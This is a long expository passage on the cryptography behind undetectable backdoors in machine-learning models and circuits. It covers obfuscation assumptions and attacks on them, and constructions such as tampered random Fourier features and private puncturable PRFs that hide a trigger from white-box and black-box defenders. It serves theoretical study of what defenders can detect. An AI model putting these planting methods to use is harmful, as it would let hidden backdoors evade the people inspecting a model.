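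It's a little surprising that anything so simple could look random. Researchers have spent two decades attacking such generators, and several candidates survive. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) showed that iO doesn't need to assume these generators are secure if a sparse version of LPN over single bits, where each equation involves only a few unknowns, is hard.

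### From functional encryption to iO

Cryptographers use the three problems to build functional encryption, then use functional encryption to build an obfuscator. An ordinary decryption key recovers the message x from a ciphertext, while a functional encryption key for a function f recovers f(x) and reveals nothing else about x.

Suppose C is a circuit with 128-bit inputs. Its obfuscation consists of 129 function keys and one ciphertext, which contains C and an empty string. The first key turns this ciphertext into two new ones, one containing C and the string 0, the other containing C and the string 1. The second key extends each of these strings by another bit, and so on, as in the tree behind the puncturable PRF. A user whose input begins with 101 follows the ciphertexts for 1, 10 and 101. After 128 steps, the last key runs C on the complete string and outputs the result, and C stays encrypted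 throughout.

This works only if encryption is unusually fast. The function behind each key has to encrypt two messages for the next level. If encrypting a message took as long as running the next level's function on it, each function would be twice as large as the one below it, and the first would be 2¹²⁸ times as large as the last. The functions stay a manageable size if encryption for a function of size m takes time proportional to m^(1−ε), for some ε > 0, times a polynomial in the security parameter.

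Pairings provide functional encryption for polynomials of degree 2, because they let a user add hidden numbers, multiply them once and compare the result with known values. To handle general functions, a standard technique called randomised encoding breaks them into pieces that each depend on only a few bits, using randomness that the simple generator expands from a short seed. But the known encodings still need polynomials of degree 4 or more.

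LPN closes the gap. Suppose that the user must compute x₁x₂x₃, which has degree 3. The person encrypting picks a secret s and publishes a₁, a₂, a₃ and

bᵢ = aᵢs + eᵢ + xᵢ (modulo p),

where the errors eᵢ are usually 0. If all three are 0, then

x₁x₂x₃ = (b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s)(b₃ − a₃s).

Multiplying this out gives public numbers times 1, s, s² and s³. If the ciphertext contains s, s² and s³ in hidden form, the user can compute the product without multiplying hidden numbers. (In the real scheme, s is a list of numbers, but much shorter than the data it covers.) The occasional errors make a few results wrong. The person encrypting knows which ones, so they add a compressed list of corrections, which the user can unpack with the one multiplication the pairing allows.

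The 2021 construction needed about six stages. One stage strengthens a weakly secure encryption scheme, and Jain, Lin and Sahai write that several published techniques for doing this shared an error in their proofs. Their 2021 construction used a technique that avoids the error, and the 2022 version skips most of the stages. A proof this long can contain an error even if all its assumptions are true, so simplifying it is worthwhile in itself.

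### Why ordinary hardness is not enough

The proof needs all three problems to be sub-exponentially hard. For a problem of size k, this means an efficient algorithm's advantage must be at most 2^(−k^c) for some constant c > 0, which is much smaller than an advantage has to be to count as negligible.

The hybrid argument needs the extra strength because it has so many steps. To show that the obfuscations of two equivalent circuits look alike, the proof replaces one circuit with the other input by input, and 128-bit circuits have 2¹²⁸ inputs. Each replacement may add a little to an examiner's advantage. To keep the total below 2⁻⁶⁰, each one must add less than 2⁻¹⁸⁸. If the advantage against a problem of size k is at most 2^(−√k), then k = 188², or about 35,000, is large enough. For n-bit inputs, k grows roughly as n², so the obfuscator still runs in polynomial time.

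A merely negligible advantage is not small enough. For example, k^(−log₂ k) is negligible, but it falls below 2⁻ⁿ only when k exceeds 2^√n, which makes the obfuscator inefficient. An algorithm that solved LPN in slightly more than polynomial time could therefore leave ordinary LPN-based encryption formally secure, but the proof of iO would no longer hold. Known attacks on LPN are much slower than that.

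This requirement arises in building iO. The backdoor theorem doesn't add to it, because its hybrid argument has only three steps, so an attacker's advantage against iO need only be negligible. Other applications have needed sub-exponentially secure iO. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) study how to obtain some of them, including obfuscation for Turing machines, from polynomially secure iO.

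### An assumption that is hard to refute

Cryptographers prefer falsifiable assumptions, meaning that an efficient referee can check whether someone has broken them. LPN is falsifiable because the referee can make up a secret and toss a coin to decide whether to send an attacker noisy equations in that secret or random numbers. The referee repeats this and counts how often the attacker guesses the coin correctly.

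With iO, the challenger supplies two circuits, the referee obfuscates one, and the challenger says which one it was. But a win only counts against the obfuscator if the circuits are equivalent, and the referee may have no efficient way to check this. Suppose the challenger submits the constant-0 circuit Z and the circuit T(G(s)), which outputs 1 on a secret input s. The challenger wins every round by running the obfuscated circuit on s. A referee who can't find s would wrongly conclude that the obfuscator is broken.

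(Someone who really has broken an obfuscator can avoid the dispute by choosing circuits with a short proof of equivalence.)

The exponential loss and the difficulty of refuting iO are related. iO's guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input, and no known efficient algorithm can check whether two circuits do. A security proof must use this equivalence somewhere, and the known proofs do so by going through every input.

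Basing iO on the three older problems helps because each is falsifiable, and anyone who broke the obfuscator would also break one of them. But their advantage against that problem might be so small that a referee would need a sub-exponential number of rounds to detect it.

The obstacle may be more serious for obfuscating quantum circuits. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026) proves that a certain restricted type of reduction can't base a related form of quantum encryption on any falsifiable assumption. The result doesn't affect iO for the ordinary circuits in the backdoor theorem.

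### What a quantum computer would break

A large quantum computer would break DLIN. Given g and g^x, consider the function F(u, v) = g^(u+xv). Its value stays the same when u decreases by x and v increases by 1. On a quantum computer, Shor's 1994 algorithm finds this kind of repetition in polynomial time, which reveals x. In the small example, a quantum examiner would compute the exponents 2, 3, 8 and 4 and do the division.

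LPN and the simple generators have no comparable repetition, and cryptographers consider both plausibly secure against quantum computers. But the construction also needs the pairing, and Jain, Lin and Sahai state that this lets a quantum computer break it in polynomial time. In the loan example, if the consultancy used this obfuscator, the backdoor might not stay hidden, because the bank could store the model file and examine it again once such a computer exists.

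### The lattice candidates

The obvious replacement is LWE. Cryptographers believe it is hard for quantum computers, and it already supports fully homomorphic encryption, but nobody has built iO from LWE alone.

Most attempts follow a plan that Brakerski, Döttling, Garg and Malavolta proposed in 2020. The obfuscator encrypts the program homomorphically, so that anyone can compute an encryption of its full output table. It then adds a short hint that decrypts this table and is meant to decrypt nothing else. Together, the encrypted program and the hint only have to be somewhat shorter than the table. If LWE is hard, even this slight compression of small programs is enough to build full iO, through a version of the functional-encryption route.

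Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) explain in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that the most natural hint is the product of a known matrix and a secret one, so an attacker can solve for the secret. Later schemes masked the hint with random noise, but other parts of the obfuscated program leaked information about the noise. Each scheme therefore needed a new assumption that LWE stays hard for someone who has that scheme's hint.

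Those assumptions have a poor record. In 2021, Hopkins, Jain and Lin found counterexamples to the assumptions behind two schemes, one by Gay and Pass and one by Wee and Wichs. A counterexample is weaker than an attack, because it shows that an assumption fails for some choice of the details it leaves open, which may not be the choice used in the scheme. Jain, Lin and colleagues went further in 2022 and gave a polynomial-time attack on the subspace flooding assumption, which underlies a third scheme, by Devadas and co-authors.

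Evasive LWE, which Wee and Tsabary introduced separately in 2022, was meant to be a more principled assumption. Everyone sees a matrix B and the noisy product sB + e, where s is secret. The hint is a matrix K with small entries such that BK equals another matrix P. Multiplying by the hint gives

(sB + e)K = sP + eK.

The assumption is that this multiplication is the only useful thing to do with K. More exactly, if sB + e looks random even alongside sP with fresh noise added, then it also looks random to someone who has K. But eK isn't fresh noise, because it depends on the hint. An attacker who can combine the results so that the sP part cancels gets equations in the noise alone, which is again a zeroizing attack.

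In 2025 several groups found attacks on evasive LWE. At the CRYPTO conference, Abhishek Jain, Mathialagan and colleagues presented a simple attack that rules out all general versions of "private-coin" evasive LWE, where the randomness used to choose P stays secret. Agrawal, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, also attacked the private-coin assumptions in two papers on restricted forms of obfuscation and encryption. One of those two papers has since changed its assumption to avoid the attack.

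Agrawal and colleagues also gave the first attacks on the public-coin version, which many cryptographers had considered safe. They broke a "circular" variant, in which the encrypted data depend on the secret key. Their only result against the plain version is a counterexample that needs an unnatural choice of noise levels, so a more careful statement of the assumption would exclude it.

These attacks also matter for attempts at practical obfuscation, such as Diamond iO, which relies on a private-coin version of evasive LWE. According to Vitalik Buterin, the more efficient of the surviving obfuscator families need bolder assumptions.

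Two newer proposals try to remove the leak instead of hiding it. With an ordinary random matrix, only one hint decrypts the table. Cini and colleagues plant a secret short vector in the matrix so that a huge number of hints work, then publish one at random.

The planted vector stays hidden if the NTRU problem is hard. NTRU is the assumption that dividing one small number or polynomial by another, modulo a larger number, gives a result that looks random. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 20 modulo 97, since 5 × 20 = 100, which is 3 modulo 97. The assumption is false for numbers this small, because anyone can try every small divisor, but real schemes use polynomials with many coefficients. The obfuscator also needs a new assumption called equivocal LWE, and Cini and colleagues list where they think attackers should look first.

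Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, use a different kind of hint. An encryption of zero depends on a random matrix R, and an "opening" of the ciphertext is any small R that reproduces it exactly. The obfuscator publishes random openings of certain ciphertexts that anyone could already compute. With evasive LWE, the hint gives an approximate equation, and the size of the discrepancy reveals something about the noise. With openings, the equation is exact, so multiplying by the hint in the obvious way gives the attacker no new information. The openings also look random on their own, so attacks that study only the hint fail.

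| Assumption | Record |
|---|---|
| LPN over large fields | No efficient attack known |
| Simple local generators | Several candidates stand, and sparse LPN can replace them |
| DLIN on pairings | No published efficient classical attack, but a quantum computer breaks it |
| Gay and Pass; Wee and Wichs | Counterexamples (2021) |
| Subspace flooding | Broken in polynomial time (2022) |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | General versions ruled out (2025) |
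| Public-coin evasive LWE | Circular variant broken; plain version needs a restriction on the noise (2025) |
| Equivocal LWE | Proposed in 2025; no attack in its proposers' analysis |
| Circular security with random openings | Proposed in 2025; no attack in its proposers' analysis |

The last two entries are only weak evidence so far. Both assumptions are about a year old, and although researchers examined them before proposing them, the same was true of several assumptions that were later broken. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that all current lattice candidates rely on new, non-standard assumptions. They also show that, assuming LWE, a way to obfuscate pseudorandom functions would be enough to build indistinguishability obfuscation.

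For a short time in 2026, it seemed that quantum computers might break LWE. In August, Daniel Simon, whose earlier work helped inspire Shor's algorithm, posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which involves finding a hidden shift from quantum states. Earlier reductions connect this problem to LWE, so a correct algorithm could have ended hope of building quantum-resistant obfuscation from lattices. But Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry soon published a result against the approach, and the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever reported in its notes to *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* that the attack "looks like it's busted". Simon revised the draft in October to respond, but Gupte and co-authors had not withdrawn their result.

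### The findings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It cited discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. Three days later the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), wrote in their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in particular software. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public, and say they don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

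The companies didn't name any algorithm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, notes that neither they nor the government have disclosed whether the findings weaken the affected standards or break them completely. The most specific public hint comes from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, which he says received a briefing. In a post that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. His advice is about what to replace and doesn't confirm what the models found.

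Pairings use elliptic curves, so the findings could matter a great deal for iO. How much depends on details that nobody has published:

- A fast, general method for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves would also work on the curves used for pairings. It would break DLIN, and with it the 2021 and 2022 constructions, on an ordinary computer.
- A method that exploits something special about the curves in common standards might not carry over, because pairings need different curves.
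- A faster way to factor RSA numbers wouldn't break DLIN by itself. But a pairing also moves the hidden exponent into a finite field, and the best factoring methods have close relatives that compute discrete logarithms there. An advance on one problem could lead to an advance on the other.
- A modest speed-up of any of these attacks would call for larger groups but leave the sub-exponential assumption, and so the theorem, intact.

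The public evidence therefore doesn't show that DLIN is broken, or even weaker. But the companies' reassurance doesn't cover DLIN, because no NIST post-quantum standard uses pairings. Someone who believed in November 2026 that DLIN was safe against ordinary computers has reason to be somewhat less confident now.

Anthropic had also published papers on lattice cryptography on November 30, and the joint statement describes the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated to them. According to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026), the papers contain a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, but using it against deployed systems would take astronomical resources. The papers don't improve on the known attacks by ordinary computers, and they don't weaken systems built on unstructured lattices.

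The 2022 construction of iO doesn't use lattices, so these papers don't affect it. Among the newer candidates, the one by Cini and colleagues is the most natural to check because it uses NTRU lattices, which are structured. Goldwasser doesn't discuss whether the attack extends to them.

### A broken candidate does not refute iO

An obfuscator loses its security proof when an attacker breaks an assumption the proof relies on, but it may still be secure. Even if an attacker breaks the obfuscator, others may remain secure, and the backdoor theorem requires only that one secure obfuscator exist. Refuting iO would mean proving that every efficient obfuscator fails. Because iO exists if P = NP, such a proof would also show that P and NP are different.

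The existence of a secure obfuscator is not enough for an actual attacker, who has to choose a particular candidate and hope it is secure. They can reduce the risk with a combiner, which merges several candidates into one obfuscator that is secure if any of them is.

Nesting is the simplest combiner. Suppose that A is an obfuscator based on pairings and B is one based on lattices, and the consultancy releases A(B(C)). Take two equivalent circuits of the same size, C₁ and C₂:

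- If B is secure, B(C₁) and B(C₂) are indistinguishable. Running A on them doesn't help an examiner, who could have done that themselves.
- If only A is secure, B(C₁) and B(C₂) may look quite different. But they still compute the same function, so once the consultancy has padded them to the same size, A hides the difference.

The argument requires both candidates to preserve the program's behaviour, even if one is insecure. Layering the obfuscators also makes the program much larger. If each one squares the size of its input, a circuit of 1,000 gates grows to a million after one layer and a trillion after two. The size stays polynomial if the number of layers is fixed, but may not if that number grows with n.

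Ananth, Jain and co-authors built a more efficient combiner in 2016, which handles polynomially many candidates. It needs an extra assumption, either that LWE is sub-exponentially hard or a similar assumption about discrete logarithms. They used it to describe a universal obfuscator, an explicit scheme that is secure under that assumption if any secure obfuscator exists, even one nobody has discovered.

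With the nested version, a bank with a quantum computer could break the pairing layer of the consultancy's model but would still have to break the lattice layer to find the backdoor.

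## Would a weaker assumption be enough?

iO on its own doesn't make backdoors hard to catch. If P = NP, efficient iO exists, but an efficient defender can still catch backdoors in circuits of any polynomial size.

Suppose each circuit in the class takes at most 10,000 bits to describe. The defender labels 700,000 random inputs with the circuit they hold and looks for any circuit in the class that fits all the labels. Checking whether a circuit fits is quick, so if P = NP, the defender can also find one quickly, bit by bit. They ask whether some fitting circuit has a description that begins with 0, set the first bit accordingly, and move on to the second. After 10,000 questions they have a complete circuit.

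That circuit is almost certainly accurate, for the same reason that enough labelled examples determine a PRF's key. The chance that any circuit wrong on more than 1% of inputs fits all 700,000 examples is less than one in 10⁴⁴. So the class is efficiently PAC learnable, and therefore efficiently defendable.

The obfuscator in this world outputs the first circuit, in some fixed order, that computes the same function as the circuit it is given. Finding that circuit uses P = NP twice. The first use makes it easy to check whether two circuits agree on every input. Since candidates are then easy to check, the second use makes it easy to find the first one that passes. The result hides everything about the original code, but the defender doesn't need to read the code.

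### Worst-case hardness is enough, given iO

The theorem relies on one-way functions for hardness. P ≠ NP is a much weaker assumption because it concerns only worst-case hardness, and nobody knows how to construct a one-way function from it in general.

With iO, a weaker assumption is enough to give one-way functions. In 2014, Komargodski, Moran and colleagues proved in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* that one-way functions exist if efficient iO exists and some problem in NP is hard, meaning that every efficient randomised algorithm for it fails at all but finitely many input lengths.

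If the obfuscator never changes a program's behaviour, the argument is short. Let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0, and let r be the random bits the obfuscator uses. The candidate one-way function maps r to the obfuscated circuit iO(Z; r).

Anyone who could invert this function 10% of the time could decide whether a logical formula C has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. They would pad C and Z to the same size, obfuscate C, and use the inverter to look for random bits with which the obfuscator turns Z into the same result.

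- If C has no solution, it always outputs 0, just as Z does. The obfuscations of C and Z look alike, so the inverter still succeeds about 10% of the time.
- If C has a solution, its obfuscation outputs 1 on some input. No choice of random bits turns Z into such a circuit, so the inverter always fails.

If a formula has no solution, the chance that the inverter fails on all 100 attempts is about 0.003%. So an efficient inverter would give an efficient randomised algorithm for NP, which contradicts the assumption.

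The test fails if the obfuscator occasionally damages a program, because some random bits might then turn Z into a circuit with a solution. Komargodski and colleagues handle this case by obfuscating twice and estimating how many choices of random bits lead from the first obfuscation to the second.

The backdoor theorem therefore holds with worst-case hardness of NP in place of one-way functions. This hardness assumption cannot be weakened much further, because if efficient randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, the learner described above would work and circuits would be defendable. Any substantial weakening of the theorem's assumptions has to come from replacing iO.

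### Backdoors from signatures and random features

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues built backdoors without obfuscation in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), two years before the circuit theorem. They define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a classifier and also outputs a secret key. The second uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from one that an honest training procedure would produce.

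Their first construction works for any classifier and needs only digital signatures, which can be built from one-way functions. A valid signature hidden in the small details of an input changes the label. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, so the backdoored classifier is just as accurate.

A signature-based backdoor protects the attacker only against black-box defenders. A white-box defender can see in the classifier's code that it checks signatures, and can run that check on a suspect input, so both static and runtime detection succeed. Kalavasis and colleagues needed iO to hide the signature check.

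The second construction survives white-box inspection, but only in certain models. One is a method called random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It computes many features of the form

cos(2π(⟨w, x⟩ + b)),

where ⟨w, x⟩ multiplies the entries of w and x in pairs and adds up the results. The method draws each w and b at random and never trains them. Training only decides how much weight each feature gets in the final sum, and the sign of that sum is the label.

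The attacker runs this procedure honestly on the real data but tampers with the random draws. For example, the attacker could secretly choose every w so that ⟨w, s⟩ is close to a half-integer, such as 3.5, for some secret vector s. Adding s to the input then shifts the phase of every cosine by about half a turn. A feature that was cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81, becomes cos(2π × 3.6), or −0.81. All the features change sign, so the label flips.

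To stay hidden, the tampered vectors must look like ordinary random ones. They do under the continuous learning with errors assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can detect this kind of periodic pattern along a secret direction. Breaking this assumption would also mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, assuming instead that it is hard to find a large cluster of mutually connected points planted in a random graph.

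This technique has an advantage over the later iO construction for neural networks. The honest model is a standard one, so nobody has to persuade buyers to accept obfuscated networks, and the backdoor stays hidden even if the attacker reveals the training data and all the random draws. But the technique depends on a layer of untrained random numbers, so unlike the iO construction, it doesn't work on arbitrary networks.

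Undetectable backdoors are also a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input flips its label. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, every input to the backdoored version would have a nearby input with the opposite label, but no efficient test could distinguish that version from a robust one.

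Neither construction shows whether a white-box defender can detect a backdoor at runtime. Christiano and colleagues point out that both guarantees concern a defender who must extract the trigger from the model, while the defender in their game is given the trigger.

### Obfuscating only pseudorandom functions

The circuit theorem doesn't use the full strength of iO, because the attacker obfuscates only a pseudorandom function and punctured versions of it. An obfuscator that handled only these programs would be enough, and it sounds much easier to build than one for all programs.

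Assuming indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) only for pseudorandom functions probably isn't weaker than assuming it for all circuits. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) shows how to build iO for all circuits from learning with errors (LWE) and a version of iO for pseudorandom functions called "average-case iO", if both are sub-exponentially secure. If both are also secure against quantum computers, so is the resulting obfuscator.

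So under this strong form of LWE, an obfuscator for pseudorandom functions is about as strong an assumption as a general one. The result may not match the backdoor theorem exactly, because the theorem needs only ordinary security, and average-case iO may require more or less than hiding a key's puncture. But the result removes most of the reason to expect that restricting the obfuscator to pseudorandom functions would easily give a weaker assumption.

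In a second result, Branco and colleagues build a weak form of iO for general circuits without a separate obfuscator. The construction uses LWE and an idealised model in which everyone has access to a particular kind of pseudorandom oracle. Its security proof covers only attackers without quantum computers.

Restricted obfuscators have uses of their own. *Pseudorandom Obfuscation and Applications* (Branco, Döttling and colleagues) defines several kinds of obfuscator for pseudorandom functions and uses lattice assumptions alone to build some applications that previously required full iO.

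### Hiding the cut instead of the program

The backdoor theorem doesn't require obfuscation, because the attacker only needs to hide where they punctured the key, not the whole program.

A punctured key from the tree construction reveals which leaf is missing, so without obfuscation a defender could check whether the suspect input corresponds to that leaf.

A privately puncturable PRF prevents this without iO, because its punctured keys don't reveal which point was punctured. Boneh, Lewi and Wu defined the idea and built examples from multilinear maps and from iO. Boneh, Kim and Montgomery built one from LWE and a related lattice problem, 1D-SIS, in *Private Puncturable PRFs From Standard Lattice Assumptions* (2017). Canetti and Chen independently reached a similar goal from LWE by a different method, which can hide more complex restrictions than a single punctured point.

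These papers came years before the backdoor game. The arguments below connecting these papers to the game are deductions from the published definitions and constructions, not theorems from any of the papers.

Three properties of the scheme matter:

- A key punctured at a point gives the original output everywhere else, except on inputs that nobody can efficiently find.
- Someone who has the punctured key can't tell the true output at the cut from a random value.
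- Someone who has the punctured key can't tell it from a key punctured at the all-zeros string, even if they chose the cut point themselves.

The attacker keeps one bit of the PRF's output and plays as follows:

1. They choose a master key K and a random point a. The original function f is the circuit that runs the punctured key K{a}.
2. The referee draws the trigger t.
3. The attacker punctures the same master key at t. The backdoored function g is the circuit that runs K{t}.

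Both functions agree with the PRF almost everywhere, so apart from a negligible fraction of inputs, they can differ only at a and t. In a 3-bit example with a = 010 and t = 101, both functions give the other six inputs the same labels.

On heads, the defender gets K{a} and an unrelated random input x. On tails, they get K{t} and t. The proof goes from one pair to the other through a key punctured at the all-zeros string, K{0}:

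(K{a}, x) → (K{0}, x) → (K{0}, t) → (K{t}, t).

Key privacy justifies the first and last steps. In the middle step, x and t are both random inputs unrelated to K{0}, so the distribution doesn't change at all. An efficient defender therefore accepts both pairs about equally often.

The attack has one flaw. A valid backdoor must change the label at t, but K{t} gives an essentially random label there, which matches the true label about half the time. When it does, g is invalid and the defender wins automatically on tails. The defender can't tell when this happens, because the true label looks random to anyone who has only K{t}.

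Suppose the defender accepts 80% of the time. They win 80% of the games that land heads. On tails, they win the half in which g is invalid and a fifth of the rest, or 60%. Overall they win 70%. In general, a defender who accepts with probability p wins with probability about

1/2 + p/4,

so the best they can do is always accept, which wins three quarters of the time.

A cap of 75% is still enough to prove that polynomial-size circuits aren't efficiently defendable. The trigger is random, so the proof can treat it as drawn in advance. The cut keys therefore don't need to be secure against someone who picks the cut point after seeing other information about the key, and that kind of security is harder to prove.

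### From three quarters to a coin toss

A later lattice construction, the shift-hiding shiftable function from Peikert and Shiehian's *Privately Constraining and Programming PRFs, the LWE Way* (2018), removes the flaw. The owner of the master key can choose any shift function H of limited size and produce a key that computes the original function plus H while hiding H.

The master key is a secret list of numbers, s. For each input x, anyone can compute a public list b_x, and the owner of s can compute ⟨s, b_x⟩ modulo a large number q. A shifted key contains an encryption of H and some noisy linear equations in s. Whoever has it can evaluate H on x while H stays encrypted, combine the result with the equations, and arrive at

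⟨s, b_x⟩ + H(x) + a small error.

Rounding removes the error. Suppose q is 1,000, and the final label is 1 for numbers between 250 and 750 and 0 otherwise. If ⟨s, b_t⟩ is 180, a key with no shift might produce 183, so the label is 0. A key that adds 500 at t might produce 683, so the label is 1. Adding half of q flips the label unless the number is so close to 250 or 750 that the error can push it across. In the real construction, q is enormous compared with the error. If random inputs landed in these border regions noticeably often, someone could solve a lattice problem that, at the sizes used, is no easier than LWE.

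The attacker can therefore start with a function f whose key has a shift of 0 everywhere. After seeing the trigger t, the attacker makes g from the same master key, with a shift of q/2 at t and 0 elsewhere. Apart from rare rounding errors, g agrees with f everywhere except at t, where it almost always differs.

The proof now takes two steps:

(f, x) → (f, t) → (g, t).

The first leaves the distribution unchanged, as in the iO proof. The second relies on shift hiding, which follows from the form of the key. If LWE is hard, the noisy equations look like random numbers even to someone who knows t. Once random numbers replace them, the decryption key for H is used only in the encryption itself, so the encryption hides whether H is zero or has a spike at t.

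An efficient defender therefore beats a coin toss by at most a negligible amount, the same conclusion that Christiano and colleagues reached with iO. The backdoor here changes a negligible fraction of inputs instead of exactly one in 2ⁿ, but the definition of efficient defendability requires only that the fraction be smaller than any inverse polynomial. A full proof would still have to set out the parameters and bound the rounding errors.

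Hidden restrictions on a pseudorandom function follow from LWE if an adversary sees only one restricted key. Peikert and Shiehian also mention that a scheme that stayed secure for two keys, with arbitrary restrictions, would be strong enough to build iO. This limit explains how their construction fits with the result on obfuscating pseudorandom functions. In the backdoor game, the attacker makes two keys from the same master key, one for f and one for g, but the defender sees only one of them.

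Watermarking, which hides an owner's mark in a program without noticeably changing what the program does, has a similar history. The first schemes for watermarking pseudorandom functions used iO, but Kim and Wu later built one without iO in *Watermarking Cryptographic Functionalities from Standard Lattice Assumptions*.

### What changes if LWE is enough

Nobody knows how to derive LWE from iO or iO from LWE, so we can't call LWE weaker in the strict logical sense. But LWE is a much safer assumption, because it is a single, long-studied problem, while the known constructions of iO rely on pairings or on newer lattice assumptions with a poor record. If the deduction above is right, the theorem about circuits should hold even against defenders with quantum computers, as long as LWE is hard for quantum computers too.

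The attack needs a fairly strong form of LWE. Errors grow as the key holder computes on encrypted data, so q must be much larger than the initial noise, and LWE gets easier as the noise shrinks relative to q. Peikert and Shiehian need the ratio of q to the initial noise to grow like exp(n^ε), where n is here the number of unknowns and ε can be any positive constant. But the problem only has to resist polynomial-time algorithms, because the two-step argument, unlike the proofs of iO, doesn't go through every input.

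LWE doesn't replace iO everywhere, though. The attacker here designs the functions from scratch, and they look random, so they are as useless for approving loans as the PRF in the original proof. Kalavasis and colleagues instead start with any trained network and hide a backdoor in it. Shift hiding offers no obvious way to do this because it conceals changes only in functions with a specific lattice structure. The LWE attack also doesn't settle whether polynomial-size formulas are defendable, since the circuits that evaluate its keys may be too deep to count as formulas.

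### One-way functions alone

One-way functions are the least an efficient attacker can get by with, at least when inputs are uniformly random. Consider the procedure that takes the attacker's random choices and a list of random inputs, and outputs the inputs with the labels that f gives them. If this procedure isn't one-way, a defender who knows the attacker's method can work backwards from labelled examples to some choices that would have produced them. Those choices define a function that fits every example. By the same counting as in the P = NP case, it agrees with f on nearly all inputs, so the defender can compare its answer on the suspect input with the circuit's. (The game also allows attackers with unlimited time, and this argument doesn't cover them, because their choice of f may not come from any efficient procedure.)

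It is less clear whether one-way functions are also sufficient. In *Programmable Distributed Point Functions*, Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues built privately puncturable PRFs from one-way functions alone, but evaluating one takes time roughly proportional to N, the number of possible inputs. The scheme is efficient only if N is polynomial, and with 128-bit inputs N is already 2¹²⁸.

With these keys, efficient defenders still win at most about 75% of the time against the attack that punctures first at a random point and then at the trigger. The punctured keys are short, so if N is large enough, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. This gap between the two kinds of defender requires assuming only that one-way functions exist.

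But it doesn't show that the class fails to be efficiently defendable. Any backdoor on N equally likely inputs changes the function's output on at least a fraction 1/N of them. The definition lets the defender require ε to be below an inverse polynomial of their choice. If they choose one below 1/N, the attacker has no valid backdoor.

Boyle and colleagues describe making the running time polynomial in log N as an outstanding open problem. If someone does that using only one-way functions, the attack will work on inputs of any length, and we will need neither iO nor LWE to show that polynomial-size circuits have no efficient defender.

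## How close is obfuscation to running on a real model?

Nobody can run iO on a useful program today. The definition only requires the obfuscator to run in polynomial time, which can still be impractically long. Vitalik Buterin estimates that the constructions with the best security proofs take more than λ¹⁰ steps, where λ is the security parameter, usually 100 or 120. For λ = 120, λ¹⁰ is about 6 × 10²⁰ steps, or roughly 20,000 years at a billion steps a second. At λ¹³, the running time would be 34 billion years, about two and a half times the age of the universe. His next post, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), estimates that these constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

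The backdoor theorem still holds because it allows both sides any polynomial amount of time, but a real consultancy has limited time to deliver its model.

### Where the time goes

In most of the constructions with good proofs, much of the computation comes from the second stage, which turns functional encryption into iO. Using each key in that stage means running the next level's encryption algorithm inside a decryption, so every gate of that algorithm becomes a long calculation on encrypted data. Buterin describes several nested layers of this, with the whole stack running again for each bit of the input.

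Each layer multiplies the overhead of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer turns one gate into 10,000 operations. Three layers then turn one gate into a trillion operations, and a 128-bit input requires 128 rounds of this. *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing* calls the two-stage structure "a bit roundabout" and says its overhead leaves general obfuscation purely theoretical.

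*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates how much computation obfuscation requires for pseudorandom functions, the programs that the attacker obfuscates in the circuit theorem. For L-bit inputs, the older second stage takes at least on the order of L⁵ times as much computation as decryption in the underlying scheme. For L = 128, L⁵ is about 34 billion.

### Diamond iO

Suegami and colleagues replace the repeated encryption with matrix multiplication. Their obfuscator encrypts the program homomorphically and puts the encrypted bits, along with the user's input bits, into noisy encodings. In simplified form, the encoding of a bit x is

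s(A − xG) + e,

where A and G are public matrices, s is secret and e is a small error. Anyone who knows the bits can compute on the encodings gate by gate. The result is tied to a matrix that depends on the circuit, so the obfuscator can publish a decryption hint that works only for someone who ran the right circuit.

The hard part is letting users choose their own input. If the obfuscator published encodings of both 0 and 1 for the same position, a user could subtract one from the other to get sG plus a small error, which reveals s. In an example with plain numbers modulo 97, s = 5, A = 20 and G = 8. The encoding of 0 is 4, with an error of 1, and the encoding of 1 is 59, with an error of −1. Subtracting the second from the first gives 42 modulo 97, and 42/8 is 5.25, so s must be 5. Using a different A for every possible input would prevent this, but 128-bit inputs would need 2¹²⁸ of them.

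Diamond iO makes the secret depend on the input instead. Each input position has two secret matrices, one for 0 and one for 1, and the input's bits select which ones to multiply. For the input 101, the secret becomes

s · S₁,₁ · S₂,₀ · S₃,₁.

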